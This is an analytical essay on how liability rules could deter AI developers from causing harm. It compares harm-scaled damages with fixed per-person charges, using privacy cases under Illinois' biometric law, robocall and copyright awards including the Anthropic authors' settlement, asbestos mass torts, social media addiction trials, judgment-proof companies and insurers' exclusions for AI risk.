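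These are Anthropic's own judgements, and a reputation for powerful models is good for its business. But keeping a product off the market costs it sales, which makes the warning more believable. Anthropic has since widened access gradually. In October 2026 it introduced three levels of access for qualified security professionals, which also cover later Mythos models. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* still warns that making models this capable generally available carries risks.

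### Assumptions that change the ranking

Full harm-scaling did best in the example partly because the developer knew the chance of failure B and every victim collected compensation. The next table changes one assumption at a time. In it, a public authority is assumed to collect the per-person charges, and the developer is assumed to be able to pay whatever it owes.

| Change to the example | Worth fixing | Fixed under full harm | Fixed at $1,000 per person affected | Fixed at $1,000 per user exposed |
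|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failure A costs each person $20 | Both | Both | A | Both |
| Failure A costs each person $20, but nobody sues over it | Both | B | A | Both |
| Failure B has a 1-in-5,000 yearly chance | Neither | Neither | A | Both |
| The developer wrongly believes that B's chance is 1 in 3,000 | B | Neither | A | Both |
| Only one victim of failure B in four collects | B | Neither | A | Both |
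| The staff can complete only one fix a year | B | B | A | A |

Nobody has a thousand years of records from which to estimate the chance of failure B. A developer skips the fix under full harm-scaling if it believes the chance is below 1 in 2,000, but under the charge per user exposed only if it believes the chance is below 1 in 10,000. Overcharging therefore has a real advantage when developers underestimate their own risks, because a developer can underestimate by more and still make the fix. But it also wastes money on failure A, and it still requires a developer that could pay at least $10 billion.

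When only one victim in four collects, the 1/q multiplier would restore the incentive, but Craswell shows that courts may not always need it. In his example, a company has a 1% risk of a toxic leak that would do $6 million of damage. A precaution would reduce the damage to $5 million, for an expected benefit of $10,000. If the company has a 25% chance of being held liable either way, the precaution reduces its expected liability by only $2,500. But if the precaution also lowers the chance of being held liable to 10%, the company saves the full $10,000 without a multiplier. Harm-scaled liability might therefore work better than the table suggests if developers with good safety records were more likely to win in court.

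The standard of liability also matters. Under a perfectly applied negligence rule, the developer would owe nothing for failure A, so a charge of $1,000 per person affected wouldn't lead it to waste money on preventing A. The developer still wouldn't fix B, because its expected payment for B would be only $10,000. Judges can stop a flat charge from applying to trivial failures, but they can't make the charge large enough for severe ones without departing from the formula.

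Charging per person affected looks much better when failure A costs each person $20 and nobody sues. The failure then does $20 million of harm a year and is worth preventing. A public authority wouldn't need to charge $1,000 per person to get it fixed, because any charge over $10 per person would make the fix worth buying.

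## Does a head count track how serious the wrong was? Evidence from privacy law

An employer that scans its workers' fingerprints without asking rarely costs them money, so liability scaled to harm would give it little reason to ask. Illinois instead set fixed damages in its 2008 Biometric Information Privacy Act (BIPA), which covers fingerprints, voiceprints, and scans of the eye, hand or face.

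Before a company collects such data, it must tell the person in writing what it is collecting, why, and for how long, and get a written release. It must also publish a schedule for destroying the data and take reasonable care to protect it. Anyone whose rights it violates can sue for $1,000 if the company was negligent or $5,000 if it was reckless or acted on purpose, or for actual damages if those are greater. Legislators gave this data special protection because people can't replace a stolen fingerprint the way they can a stolen password.

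The fixed sums depend on how careless the company was, but not on how dangerous its practice was. An employer that keeps fingerprints on a secure server and an app that sells face scans to strangers face the same amounts per violation, though the app might break more of the law's rules.

### From no lawsuits to $17 billion

Legislators passed BIPA unanimously, but according to *Clarifying Biometric Privacy Rights* (2025), no one sued under it for nearly a decade. During that time, companies bought fingerprint time clocks, and many of these companies probably didn't know about the law. Multiplying a penalty can't make a company more careful if the company doesn't know the penalty exists.

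In January 2019, the Illinois Supreme Court decided *Rosenbach v. Six Flags*, a case under the state's Biometric Information Privacy Act (BIPA). An amusement park had taken a 14-year-old boy's fingerprint for his season pass, and his mother sued. Six Flags argued that he had suffered no actual harm, but the court ruled that a violation of his rights under the act was enough. Edgeworth Economics' *Analyzing Biometric Data Privacy Class Action Settlements* (2024) counts fewer than five BIPA cases a year on average from 2009 to 2018, and at least 130 in every year after that.

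The court had not yet said what counted as one violation. Latrina Cothron, a manager at the hamburger chain White Castle, had to scan her fingerprint each time she used a work computer or looked at her pay records. In February 2023, in *Cothron v. White Castle*, the court ruled 4–3 that each scan gave her a new claim. White Castle estimated that if she sued on behalf of as many as 9,500 current and former workers, it could owe more than $17 billion, or about $1.8 million per worker.

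The majority of the Illinois Supreme Court thought counting every violation would encourage companies to comply, according to Wilson Elser's *Illinois Supreme Court Expands Private Entities' Exposure to Liability, Damages*. The majority accepted that the result might be "annihilative liability" but left that problem to the legislature. The dissenters argued that a worker loses control of her fingerprint only once, at the first scan.

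The majority's argument about compliance seems weak for a precaution as cheap as a written release. Suppose each release costs $5, for a total of $47,500 for 9,500 workers. If White Castle would owe $1,000 per worker for skipping them, a total of $9.5 million, the releases are worth getting when the chance of having to pay is above 0.5%. If it would owe $17 billion, they are worth getting when the chance is above one in 358,000. The larger liability would not have changed the decision of an employer that took the law seriously, which would have gotten the releases anyway, or of one that had never heard of the law.

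### One driver and 1,500 scans

The first BIPA trial, against the railway company BNSF, ended four months before the White Castle ruling. BNSF had made truck drivers scan their fingerprints at its railyard gates. In October 2022 a federal jury found 45,600 reckless or intentional violations, one for each driver. At $5,000 per violation, BNSF owed $228 million.

Judge Matthew Kennelly kept the verdict but threw out the award in June 2023. He reasoned that damages under the law are discretionary, so BNSF was entitled to have a jury set them (Claims Journal, 2023). A second trial could have led to a larger award, because the first jury had counted drivers, and counting every scan, as *Cothron* now allowed, would have multiplied the total (Kelley Drye, *Waters No Less Rocky After Landmark BIPA Settlement*). BNSF settled for $75 million, or about $1,640 per driver before legal fees.

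In August 2024 the Illinois legislature amended the law so that a company that repeatedly collects the same data from the same person by the same method owes that person "at most, one recovery". The amendment didn't say whether this limit applied to lawsuits already filed. The Seventh Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Illinois, heard arguments on that question in February 2026. One judge said that "billions of dollars of consequences turn on how we label the change", according to Law360's *Reginald Clay v. Union Pacific Railroad Company*.

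Reginald Clay, a truck driver, said Union Pacific had made him scan his fingerprint about 1,500 times. At $5,000 a scan, he could have asked for $7.5 million. On 1 April the court ruled that the amendment covered pending cases, which cut his maximum to $5,000. *Seventh Circuit Holds BIPA Amendment Applies Retroactively* (Maatman, Ryan and Zmick, 2026) explains that the judges treated the amendment as a change to the remedy because companies' duties had stayed the same. Under Illinois law, such a change can apply to pending cases.

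The table compares the two ways of counting. Where a case provides a count, the table multiplies it by $5,000. The White Castle estimate is the company's own.

| Case | People | Possible total per scan | Possible total per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Clay v. Union Pacific* | 1 | $7.5 million | $5,000 |
| *Cothron v. White Castle* | 9,500 | More than $17 billion | $47.5 million |
| *Rogers v. BNSF* | 45,600 | Unknown, since the jury didn't count scans | $228 million |

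The number of people scanned tracks the seriousness of the wrong better than the number of scans. A thief who broke into Union Pacific's records would have got the same fingerprint whether Clay had scanned it once or 1,500 times. A company that ignores the law for years seems more blameworthy than one that ignores it for a day, but its blame doesn't seem to grow in proportion to the number of scans.

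The amount owed per worker also changed too much to guide employers. An employer that installed a fingerprint clock in 2018 might have expected to owe an uninjured worker nothing. After *Cothron* it could have owed that worker millions, and after *Clay* $5,000. Illinois took 16 years to define the unit of liability, and some questions remain open. Duffy, Ortiz and Moore (2026) list them in *Steps For Employers After 7th Circ. BIPA Retroactivity Ruling*. Illinois courts could still disagree with *Clay*. A company that collects a fingerprint in two ways, or passes it to two recipients, may owe more than one payment. The amendment also doesn't expressly limit payments for selling the data or failing to protect it.

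### Time clocks and face scans

Most BIPA defendants were ordinary employers. If a penalty per person tracked seriousness, the companies with the most dangerous practices would probably attract the most lawsuits instead. In *Who Benefits from BIPA?*, Harger (2023) reviewed state and federal cases and found that 88% concerned fingerprint clocks and similar ways of recording working hours. Harger wrote the study for Chamber of Progress, a technology industry group that has reason to make the law look misdirected.

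*The Who, Why, and Where of Biometric Privacy Litigation* (Fensom, Lehmann and colleagues, 2025) examined 909 federal cases and found a more even split, with workers suing in 58% and consumers in 42%. The two studies are compatible because time-clock disputes mostly stay in state court. Both suggest that lawyers brought cases where violations were easy to find and count. An employer's payroll records list everyone who used the clock, and its software may log every scan.

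Some practices don't appear in the count at all because BIPA exempts state and local government agencies. Iris scans made up 13% of biometric checks between 2004 and 2016 but only 1% of the federal cases, which Fensom and colleagues attribute to governments' heavy use of them. A police force that scans faces in a crowd could do far more damage to someone's life than a restaurant's time clock, but nobody can recover $1,000 per face from it under BIPA.

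Defenders of the suits against employers reasonably answer that a worker who refuses to use the time clock may lose her job, while a customer who dislikes face scanning can usually avoid the app. Consent matters more when refusing has serious consequences. This makes the typical case more serious than it looks, but it doesn't explain why a worker who clocks in and out for lunch should have twice the claim of one who doesn't.

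Settlement amounts don't track how serious the practices were either. Facebook paid $650 million, or about $93 for each of the nearly seven million class members, over a feature that built face templates from photos to suggest whom to tag. BNSF paid about 17 times as much per person for checking drivers' fingerprints at a railyard gate. Part of the difference reflects BNSF's weaker bargaining position, since a jury had already found it liable. But building a template that can pick someone out of other people's photos seems at least as serious as checking a fingerprint at a gate.

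Clearview AI is probably the clearest example of a serious wrong. It collected billions of photos from the internet and sold police a tool for identifying strangers. Charging per person produced a claim far larger than the company could pay, so in 2025 the people suing it accepted a 23% stake in it instead. That stake was then worth about $52 million, and the victims now gain if Clearview's business grows.

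### What companies changed

Besides Facebook and BNSF, TikTok settled for $92 million over face scans, the dating apps Bumble and Badoo for $40 million, and the time-clock maker Kronos for $15.3 million. Instagram settled for $68.5 million, according to Corporate Compliance Insights. Harger contrasts the average of $506 that individuals received in consumer settlements with the $11.5 million that went to each law firm. The comparison is a little unfair because one firm may represent millions of people, but it shows that the lawyers had the strongest reason to sue.

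Some companies also changed their practices. In November 2021, nine months after a judge approved its settlement, Facebook said it would shut down its face recognition system and delete the templates of more than a billion people. The company cited public concern and unclear rules, so the settlement was at most one of several causes. In 2022, Clearview agreed to stop selling its face database to most private businesses anywhere in the United States.

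Other companies kept products or features out of Illinois. Sony doesn't sell its robot dog Aibo there because the dog recognises its owners' faces, and Google turned off face recognition on its Nest home cameras in the state. Analysis Group's *Biometric Information Privacy Laws, Uncertainty, and Consumer Experience* says that companies have restricted products and features partly because of the large sums they might owe. Analysis Group, which sells expert advice for lawsuits, asks whether such laws hurt the consumers they are meant to protect. They may hurt people who want a camera that can tell their children from a burglar.

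Nobody seems to have measured how many companies began asking for consent because of BIPA. The closest study is *Regulating Facial Processing Technologies* (2022), which examines court proceedings and warns that the way courts apply the law to face-processing software may give its developers unintended and undesirable incentives. It doesn't compare how companies behave in Illinois and elsewhere, as Zabinski and Black did for hospitals.

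Supporters of the law can point to the quiet decade before *Rosenbach* as evidence that companies took notice only when the totals became frightening. OnLabor, a blog on labour law, notes that of the three states with such laws, only Illinois lets individuals sue. But Texas got $1.4 billion from Meta in 2024 over the same face-tagging feature, under a law that only its attorney general can enforce. Large penalties therefore seem to get a company's attention whether individuals or the state collect them.

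Fewer lawsuits were filed after the amendment reduced total damages. TMA News' *Illinois' Biometric Law Update leads to Dramatic Drop in Lawsuit Filings*, from a trade association that lobbied for the amendment, reports 427 new BIPA cases in 2024 and 150 in 2025. The association interprets the drop as fewer pointless suits, but a supporter of the old rule could interpret it as less enforcement of a law that companies still break. The number of filings is consistent with both views. Some of the drop may also come from employers that had finally obtained the required releases.

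The rare but severe failure in this field is the theft of a database of fingerprints or faces, which people can never change. BIPA has a mixed effect on that risk. If an employer collects a release from every worker but stores their fingerprints carelessly, it removes the easiest ground for a lawsuit without making theft any less likely. Workers could still sue over the careless storage, but that is harder to prove than a missing release.

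On the other hand, a charge per person gives a company a reason to hold less data. Duffy and colleagues advise employers to consider dropping biometric systems that bring little benefit. An employer that goes back to plastic badges has no fingerprints for anyone to steal, so a penalty for a common paperwork failure can also prevent a disaster. The same could happen if AI developers owed money for each person whose conversations they kept without permission. But holding less data wouldn't prevent a failure like the dangerous drug advice in the earlier example, which a chatbot could give without keeping anybody's data.

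### The alert nobody read

The US Constitution limits who can collect damages in federal court without proving harm. The credit agency TransUnion used to put an alert on a person's file if their name matched one on a government list of terrorists and drug traffickers. It compared only first and last names, so it flagged many innocent people. Sergio Ramirez learned of his alert when a car dealer refused to sell to him, and he sued on behalf of 8,185 people with the same kind of alert.

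A jury awarded statutory and punitive damages to all 8,185 class members. In *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021), the Supreme Court ruled five to four that most of them had no right to sue in federal court over the false alerts. TransUnion had sent reports on 1,853 of them to businesses during the months at issue, and the Court treated that as a real injury, similar to defamation. The other 6,332 had the same alert in their files, but no business had received it. The Court compared this to writing an insulting letter and leaving it in a desk drawer.

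The ruling brings the head count closer to the number of people harmed, since it removed 77% of the class. It also makes liability depend on luck again, since the people TransUnion didn't have to pay had avoided harm only because nobody asked for their reports in time. If Congress passed a law that gave $1,000 to every user exposed to a dangerous chatbot, users who weren't harmed probably couldn't collect it in federal court, where exposure to a risk of future harm alone isn't enough for damages.

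State courts can set their own rules about who may sue, and Illinois courts let uninjured people sue under *Rosenbach*, so the same claim can succeed in one court and fail in another. Fensom and colleagues note that companies typically moved BIPA class actions to federal court, where judges dismissed them because nobody had shown a concrete injury. A state authority that sues for civil penalties in its own courts, as New Mexico did against Meta, avoids this problem because its case doesn't depend on any individual's right to sue.

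### When lawful sums add up to too much

The Constitution may also limit the total penalty, even when the amount for each violation is lawful. ViSalus, a company that sold weight-loss products through a network of salespeople, made about 1.85 million automated calls that broke a federal telemarketing law. The law sets $500 per call, so Judge Michael Simon ordered the company to pay $925 million. Its lawyer called this a "death sentence" and asked for less than a dollar per call. Simon refused, explaining that the penalty was enormous because there were so many violations (Insurance Journal, *Federal Judge Upholds $925M Damages Verdict in Oregon Robocall Case*, 2020).

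In 2022 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, sent the case back to the trial judge. The Congressional Research Service summarises the ruling, *Wakefield v. ViSalus*, as holding that total damages can violate the Constitution in extreme circumstances even if the amount for each violation does not. The total must be so "severe and oppressive" that it is wholly out of proportion to the offence and obviously unreasonable. Judges have to consider the law's purpose and how bad the conduct was, so the limit on damages depends partly on the seriousness of the wrong, which a count alone leaves out.

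In February 2024 the trial court declined to say whether $925 million was too much. It planned to first ask the people who received the calls to claim their money, according to Klotz (2024) in *Questions Persist After Ruling Skirts $925M TCPA Award Issue*. The court thought that typically no more than 15% would do so. In that case ViSalus would pay at most $139 million, and the court might let it keep the rest. Klotz, who defends companies in such cases, complains that the court never explained why $139 million would be acceptable.

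Returning unclaimed money to the company undoes one of the main advantages of charging per person, because the company's payment again depends on how many victims come forward.

Other courts have chosen very different sums for similar calls. In *Golan v. FreeEats*, an appeals court approved a cut from $1.6 billion to $32 million, according to JD Supra, a site that publishes lawyers' commentary. That is $10 per call instead of $500. In another class action, a trial judge allowed $8.3 million of the $91 million the plaintiffs sought. Inside Class Actions' *Ninth Circuit Gives Plaintiffs Second Chance at $91 Million in Statutory Damages* (2024) reports that the Ninth Circuit told him to reconsider because he had used the test for punitive damages.

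Defenders of charging per person welcome judges' power to reduce awards. The Illinois Supreme Court relied on this power in *Cothron*, saying that a trial judge could set an amount that would deter violations "without destroying defendant's business" (quoted in Arnold & Porter, 2023). The law firm calls this limit "hollow". *Clay* strengthened it somewhat by reading BIPA's sums as maximums rather than amounts a court must award (Sidley, *Seventh Circuit Limits Potential Damages Under BIPA, Holds 2024 Amendment Applies Retroactively*, 2026).

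I find the defence only half convincing. It addresses the fear that a clerical mistake will bankrupt a company that goes to trial. But most companies settle without knowing whether a judge would have charged $500 or $10. The reductions will also mainly benefit the companies with the most users. A $500 penalty for each of 100 million chatbot users comes to $50 billion, or 54 times the ViSalus award, and a court would very likely cut it. A start-up with 10,000 users would owe $5 million and might get no reduction. The penalty therefore stops growing above some number of users, and no developer can tell in advance what that number is.

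### Half a million books

*Bartz v. Anthropic* shows what a fixed sum per work, rather than per person, can cost an AI company. Anthropic had downloaded books from two pirate libraries, LibGen and PiLiMi, and authors sued. American copyright law sets statutory damages for each work copied, however many people wrote or read it. Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion, and a judge gave final approval on 20 July 2026.

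The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Final Approval of Class Action Settlement* (2026) puts the number of works at 482,460, so the settlement pays about $3,000 per work before costs and fees. The law would have allowed any of the amounts in the table below.

| Sum per work | Where it comes from | Total for 482,460 works |
|---|---|---|
| $200 | The lowest sum the notice to authors mentioned | $96 million |
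| $750 | The usual minimum, and the most common award | $362 million |
| About $3,000 | The settlement | $1.5 billion |
| $150,000 | The highest sum the notice mentioned | $72 billion |

The number of books counted mattered as much as the amount paid for each. A judge found in 2025 that Anthropic had downloaded more than seven million pirated copies. At $3,000 per copy, it would have owed more than $21 billion. But many copies were duplicates, and the settlement excluded any book that lacked a standard identification number or was not registered with the Copyright Office in time. Anthropic took the excluded books in the same way, yet an author whose publisher forgot to register a book gets nothing from the settlement, though she can still sue on her own.

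More than 20 authors and others objected that $1.5 billion was too little, some because the law allowed up to $150,000 per work. The judge answered that a trial was risky and quoted a warning from the Facebook case that a verdict of several billion dollars might violate the company's right to due process. Doubt about large totals therefore lowered the price of a settlement, even though no court had ruled any particular total too high.

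The $3,000 payment doesn't track the harm to each author. The copyright owners of a bestseller and a forgotten textbook get the same amount, and neither lost nearly that much from one missing sale. But the payment makes sense as a deterrent. If a copy of each book costs $20, Anthropic could have bought all 482,460 for under $10 million. That would have been cheaper than pirating them even if the company had expected only a 1-in-150 chance of having to pay for its piracy.

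A fixed sum works well here because each violation had a cheap remedy and someone could list the victims. The settlement's administrator sent notices to almost 600,000 possible owners, and by April people had claimed 91% of the works, whereas the ViSalus court expected 15% of victims to file claims. An escaped computer worm has no such remedy or list of victims.

The authors gave up their claims over Anthropic's past copying but not over what its models output. If a model reproduces a chapter for a million users, the book's copyright owner can still sue. Statutory damages are set per work, so she could ask for up to $150,000 whether one user or all of them read the chapter. She could seek more only by proving a larger loss.

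## Can harm to very many people be proved and paid for? Evidence from mass torts

Harm-scaled liability gives a company a reason to be careful only if injured people can prove their claims and the company still has money to pay them. Both conditions can fail in a mass tort, where many people claim injury from the same product or conduct. American courts have learned most about this from asbestos, a mineral fibre in old insulation that can cause cancer decades after someone breathes it in.

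In a 1991 report quoted by the U.S. Supreme Court in *Amchem Products, Inc. v. Windsor* (1997), a committee of federal judges dated knowledge of the danger of asbestos to the 1930s, mass exposure to the 1940s and 1950s, the first injuries to the 1960s and the flood of lawsuits to the 1970s. Only about $1 in every $3 spent reached victims, and the rest went to transaction costs.

Delay weakens deterrence even when every victim eventually collects. A company that will owe $1 million in 40 years, and can earn 5% a year until then, needs to set aside only about $142,000 today. Many AI failures will do their damage sooner. A dangerous drug dose, for example, takes hours to hurt someone. But harm to a child who grows up confiding in a chatbot might take years to appear, and the developer might not exist by then.

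### Exposed but not yet ill

From 1985 to 1988, Michael Buckley, a pipefitter for a commuter railway, spent about an hour of each working day removing asbestos insulation, which often covered him in dust. One of his experts estimated that the exposure had added 1% to 5% to his risk of death from cancer or another asbestos disease. He had no symptoms, but he sued for his distress and the cost of future check-ups.

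In the U.S. Supreme Court case *Metro-North Commuter Railroad Co. v. Buckley* (1997), Buckley lost on both claims even though the railway admitted it had been careless. The justices worried about unpredictable liability, a flood of trivial claims and the difficulty of telling real from invented distress. The evidence about Buckley was mixed, since he had kept working with insulation when he could have transferred and had kept smoking.

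If 1,000 workers had run the same risk, 10 to 50 of them would die of it. The railway would owe money only to those workers, and only once they fell ill. Some courts make it very hard to win a claim before then. In California, a healthy person who sues for negligence over fear of cancer must show that they are more likely than not to develop it.

Medical monitoring, the check-ups Buckley asked for, is a compromise between charging for exposure and charging for harm. The company pays for everyone it put at risk, but the amount depends on what the check-ups cost. Screening 1 million people at $200 each would cost $200 million. The U.S. Supreme Court refused to let Buckley collect such costs as a lump sum, and noted that courts that allow monitoring claims have tended to limit them.

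*Buckley* interpreted a federal law on railway workers, but it has influenced state courts too. A brief by the U.S. Department of Justice cites an Alabama decision that relied on *Buckley* to reject monitoring claims from people without an injury or illness. A chatbot user who received dangerous advice and ignored it would probably have an even weaker claim than Buckley, because he had inhaled asbestos dust. A state may have more success than individual users. New Mexico won a fund from Meta that includes money for screening, without any teenager having to sue for it.

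In *Amchem*, twenty former asbestos manufacturers tried to settle with the injured and the merely exposed together. The settlement they negotiated covered hundreds of thousands of people, perhaps millions, who had not yet sued. It set payments for four categories of disease and limited how many claims the companies would pay each year. People who had only been exposed would get nothing for distress, added risk or monitoring.

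The U.S. Supreme Court ruled that these people had too little in common to form one class. Those already ill wanted generous payments at once, while those who might fall ill later needed a large fund that kept up with inflation. The justices also doubted that any notice could properly reach people who didn't know they had been exposed. A class action over a faulty chatbot could split in the same way if some users were already injured and others feared harm later.

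According to *An Experiment in Law Reform*, most states with many asbestos cases later adopted the settlement's central idea of making people without an impairment wait so that money remained for the sick. This is an argument against charging per person exposed when a company's money is limited. Suppose a developer has $1.5 billion and pays $1,000 to each of 1 million exposed users. If 1,000 of them later suffer injuries worth $1 million each, the developer has $500 million left to pay $1 billion in claims.

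### One public price for thousands of claims

When a class action won't work, judges often hold a few test trials, known as bellwethers, and let the results guide settlement of the other cases. Claims Journal's *Snap Finalizing Settlement to Avoid LA Trial on Addiction Claims* (2026) explains that these trials show how strong each side's evidence is and how much the remaining cases are worth.

The first bellwether trial over social media addiction ended in Los Angeles on 25 March 2026. The plaintiff, a 20-year-old woman known as Kaley or K.G.M., said she had become addicted to Instagram and YouTube as a child. Daily Journal's *Landmark verdict targets social media design, awards $6 million* (2026) reports that the jury awarded her $3 million in compensatory damages and $3 million in punitive damages. Meta's share was $4.2 million (70%), and Google's was $1.8 million.

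In June the trial judge, Carolyn Kuhl, denied a new trial. The companies had argued that federal law protects them from liability for what users post, but Kuhl found substantial evidence that Instagram's design had harmed Kaley regardless of what content she saw (Sunil, 2026, *Google and Meta denied new trial in social media addiction lawsuit*). Both companies appealed in July, according to ABC News' *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction* (2026).

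Ortutay and Huamani (2026), in *Yes, Mark Zuckerberg’s social media products are harmful for children*, give Meta's 2025 revenue as $201 billion, or $4.2 million about every 11 minutes. The verdict therefore matters only as an indication of what other claims might cost. Sunil counts more than 3,300 similar suits in California's state courts. At $6 million each, they would cost the companies $19.8 billion, and at $3 million each, without punitive damages, $9.9 billion. Both totals are guesses based on one plaintiff's verdict, and many of the other plaintiffs may have milder injuries or weaker evidence.

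No second jury had decided damages by early November. Kitson (2026) reports in *Snap settles US social media trial days after Meta* that the next plaintiff, known as R.K.C., settled with Snap, TikTok and YouTube before a trial due in August, then dropped the claims against Meta. Two more teenagers settled with all four companies before opening statements in November. The terms were confidential.

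Settling saves companies legal fees and, as Kitson points out, keeps their executives off the witness stand and their internal documents private. But secret settlements make test trials less useful for deterrence, because an AI developer deciding how much to spend on safety can't learn what an injury would cost from an unpublished payment. The cases that reach a verdict may also be unusual, because companies have most reason to settle the ones they expect to lose badly.

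The verdict may have increased the number of claims as well as their price. Sunil reports a surge in advertising for new plaintiffs after the Los Angeles and New Mexico verdicts. This fits Hylton and Miceli's warning that larger awards lead more victims to sue.

State governments reached far larger settlements than any individual did. In August, Meta agreed to pay up to $18 billion to end a trial over teenage addiction and settle claims from nearly every state, according to Associated Press' *Meta reaches $18B settlement with states over teen social media addiction* (2026), though Kitson puts the figure at more than $18 billion. This settlement concerned teenagers, so it is probably separate from the one over Facebook's privacy statements, for which Hendricks reported $459 million.

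In *Cimino v. Raymark Industries*, a Texas judge tried to use sample trials more directly. Juries decided the damages of 160 people with asbestos diseases, and the judge planned to apply the averages to more than 2,000 others. A federal appeals court rejected the plan in 1998 because each defendant had a right to a jury decision on each person's claim. The averages might have given the companies roughly the right total to pay, but tort law also requires proof that a particular company hurt a particular person.

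### Which user did the chatbot harm?

A plaintiff usually has to show that a product can cause a certain kind of injury, and then that it caused theirs. Both are contested for social media. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, testified that research hasn't proved that social media causes mental health harms, and Ortutay and Huamani note that psychiatry's main diagnostic manual doesn't recognise social media addiction as a disorder. The Los Angeles jury found that the companies' negligence was a substantial factor in Kaley's problems. It didn't have to find that the platforms were the only cause.

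Large numbers of users make the average effect of a fault easier to detect, but they don't identify its victims. Suppose 10,000 of a chatbot's 100 million users would have a severe breakdown in any given year anyway, and a fault adds another 2,000. Researchers could measure the increase, but each of the 12,000 people could say only that there was a one-in-six chance that the chatbot was responsible. In general:

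chance that the fault was responsible = added cases ÷ all cases

In an ordinary civil case, the plaintiff has to show that their claim is more likely true than not. That rule would produce strange results if statistics were the only evidence. The table assumes that each breakdown costs $1 million and that everyone who can win a lawsuit files one.

| Breakdowns the fault adds | Chance it caused any one case | Harm done | Owed if the chance must exceed 50% | Owed if each person gets damages in proportion to the chance |
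|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 17% | $2 billion | Nothing | $2 billion |
| 9,000 | 47% | $9 billion | Nothing | $9 billion |
| 12,000 | 55% | $12 billion | $22 billion | $12 billion |

Under the 50% rule, a developer could save $22 billion by preventing 3,000 of the 12,000 breakdowns, and nothing by preventing the other 9,000. Paying people in proportion to the chance that the chatbot caused their breakdown would fix the incentive, but it would also pay thousands of people the chatbot never hurt and underpay those it did.

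Harm from a chatbot can be easier to prove than harm from asbestos because chatbots leave a transcript. If a chatbot recommended ten times the safe dose of a drug and the user took it that evening, a plaintiff can connect the two without statistics. Transcripts help less when the harm builds up over months of ordinary conversation, and they don't help at all when a computer worm requested by one user harms a stranger.

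The best evidence about average effects would come from developers. A company that gives an update to half its users a week early can compare the two groups, much as a drug company compares patients on a new medicine with those on a placebo. Plaintiffs would need a court order to see the results.

### When the company runs out of money

Even a proven claim is worth little against a company that can't pay. Shavell showed in *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986) that such a company ignores any liability beyond its assets.

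Amir, Chriki and Omer (2026), in *Spreading the Risk of Scalable Legal Services*, apply the point to start-ups that sell legal advice written by AI. Such a company can serve thousands of people at little cost, so a systematic error could do far more damage than the company could pay for. If its model got a filing deadline wrong, for example, every customer with that type of claim could lose their case. Amir, Chriki and Omer add that the tool's success with most customers can hide these failures, which weakens the pressure to fix them.

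Shavell also found that the problem is less severe under negligence than under strict liability. One example is the testing programme that costs $10 million a year and halves a 1% chance of a $5 billion failure. Under strict liability, a developer that runs the tests still pays for the failures that remain, so testing saves it 0.5% of its assets a year and is worth buying only if it has at least $2 billion in assets. Under negligence, a developer that runs the tests owes nothing, so testing saves it 1% of its assets a year and is worth buying at $1 billion. This works only if courts know which tests a careful developer would have run.

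Johns-Manville, once the largest American asbestos producer, filed for bankruptcy in August 1982 with a net worth of about $1.1 billion. By then some 16,000 people had sued it, according to the federal appeals court in *Kane v. Johns-Manville* (1988). The company expected 50,000 to 100,000 more suits and estimated its potential liability at about $2 billion.

That estimate was much too low. A trust set up to pay the victims began work in 1988. It paid claims in full at first but soon ran short of money. From 1995 it paid 10% of a claim's value, and from 2001 only 5%. Someone whose illness the trust valued at $100,000 might receive $100,000, $10,000 or $5,000, depending mostly on when they claimed. Each victim's payment shrank because there were so many other victims, whereas harm-scaling is supposed to make a company's costs grow with the number of people harmed.

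Manville had sold asbestos for decades before it could have foreseen bankruptcy, so its case doesn't prove that limited assets made anybody careless. Akey and Appel (2021) provide better evidence in *The Limits of Limited Liability*, which studies a 1998 US Supreme Court decision that made it harder to hold a parent company liable for cleaning up its subsidiary's pollution. Courts in some regions had already followed a similar rule, so the decision changed little there but gave parent companies elsewhere new protection.

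Akey and Appel compared toxic emissions from the two groups' subsidiaries before and after the decision. Emissions rose by 5% to 9% at subsidiaries whose parents gained protection. These subsidiaries hadn't increased production, but they seem to have invested less in equipment that reduces pollution.

The effect is moderate, and it concerns routine pollution instead of rare disasters. Still, the study measures what companies did when their owners had less to lose, which few studies of liability do. It also suggests a risk that a rich AI developer could put its most dangerous product in a subsidiary with few assets. A penalty scaled to harm would then deter the developer about as much as it deters a start-up.

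### What a large developer could pay

Meta, which builds AI models as well as social networks, is a useful upper benchmark because it publishes its accounts and has recently had to pay very large sums. The table compares several losses with Meta's 2025 profit of about $60 billion and with a start-up's $20 million. The last two rows show the hypothetical drug-dose failure and the version ten times as harmful.

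| Loss | Amount | Time for Meta to earn it in profit | Could the start-up pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Los Angeles verdict | $6 million | Under an hour | Yes |
| Anthropic's settlement with authors | $1.5 billion | 9 days | No |
| Meta's settlement with the states | $18 billion | Under 4 months | No |
| Dangerous drug advice | $20 billion | 4 months | No |
| A failure ten times as harmful | $200 billion | Over 3 years | No |

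A company like Meta could probably pay for all of these losses except the last without going bankrupt. Liability that grows with the harm can therefore work for the largest developers in most cases where their own users are injured, if the victims can prove their injuries. It works much less well for small companies, and for any company if the harm reaches hundreds of billions of dollars.

A developer's market value can overstate what victims would collect. Much of that value depends on the profits investors expect in the future, and a disaster that killed thousands of people would reduce it just when the developer needed to sell shares or borrow to pay them. A company that spends most of its income on computing could be worth far more than Meta's profits and still have little cash to pay a judgment.

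### One fault in 10,000 policies

Insurance can enable a company with few assets to pay damages. Insurers normally rely on most of their customers having no accident in a given year, but that assumption is less safe with AI because thousands of businesses use the same few models.

Suppose an insurer covers 10,000 businesses, each with a 1% yearly chance of losing $1 million because of an AI error. If the errors are unrelated, the insurer should expect about 100 claims a year, or $100 million, and would very rarely need more than $130 million. If all the businesses use one model with one possible fault, the average is still $100 million a year, but the insurer pays nothing in 99 years out of 100 and $10 billion in the other. If it set aside $130 million a year, it would need 77 years to save $10 billion.

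Insurers have reacted to the risk of correlated losses, in which one fault causes many losses at once. In November 2025 the Financial Times reported that AIG, Great American and W. R. Berkley had asked US regulators for permission to offer policies that exclude AI liabilities. AIG said it had no plans to use the exclusions yet. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI that took effect in January 2026. Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon told the Financial Times that insurers could absorb a loss of $400 million or $500 million at one company, but not a developer's mistake that caused 1,000 or 10,000 losses at once.

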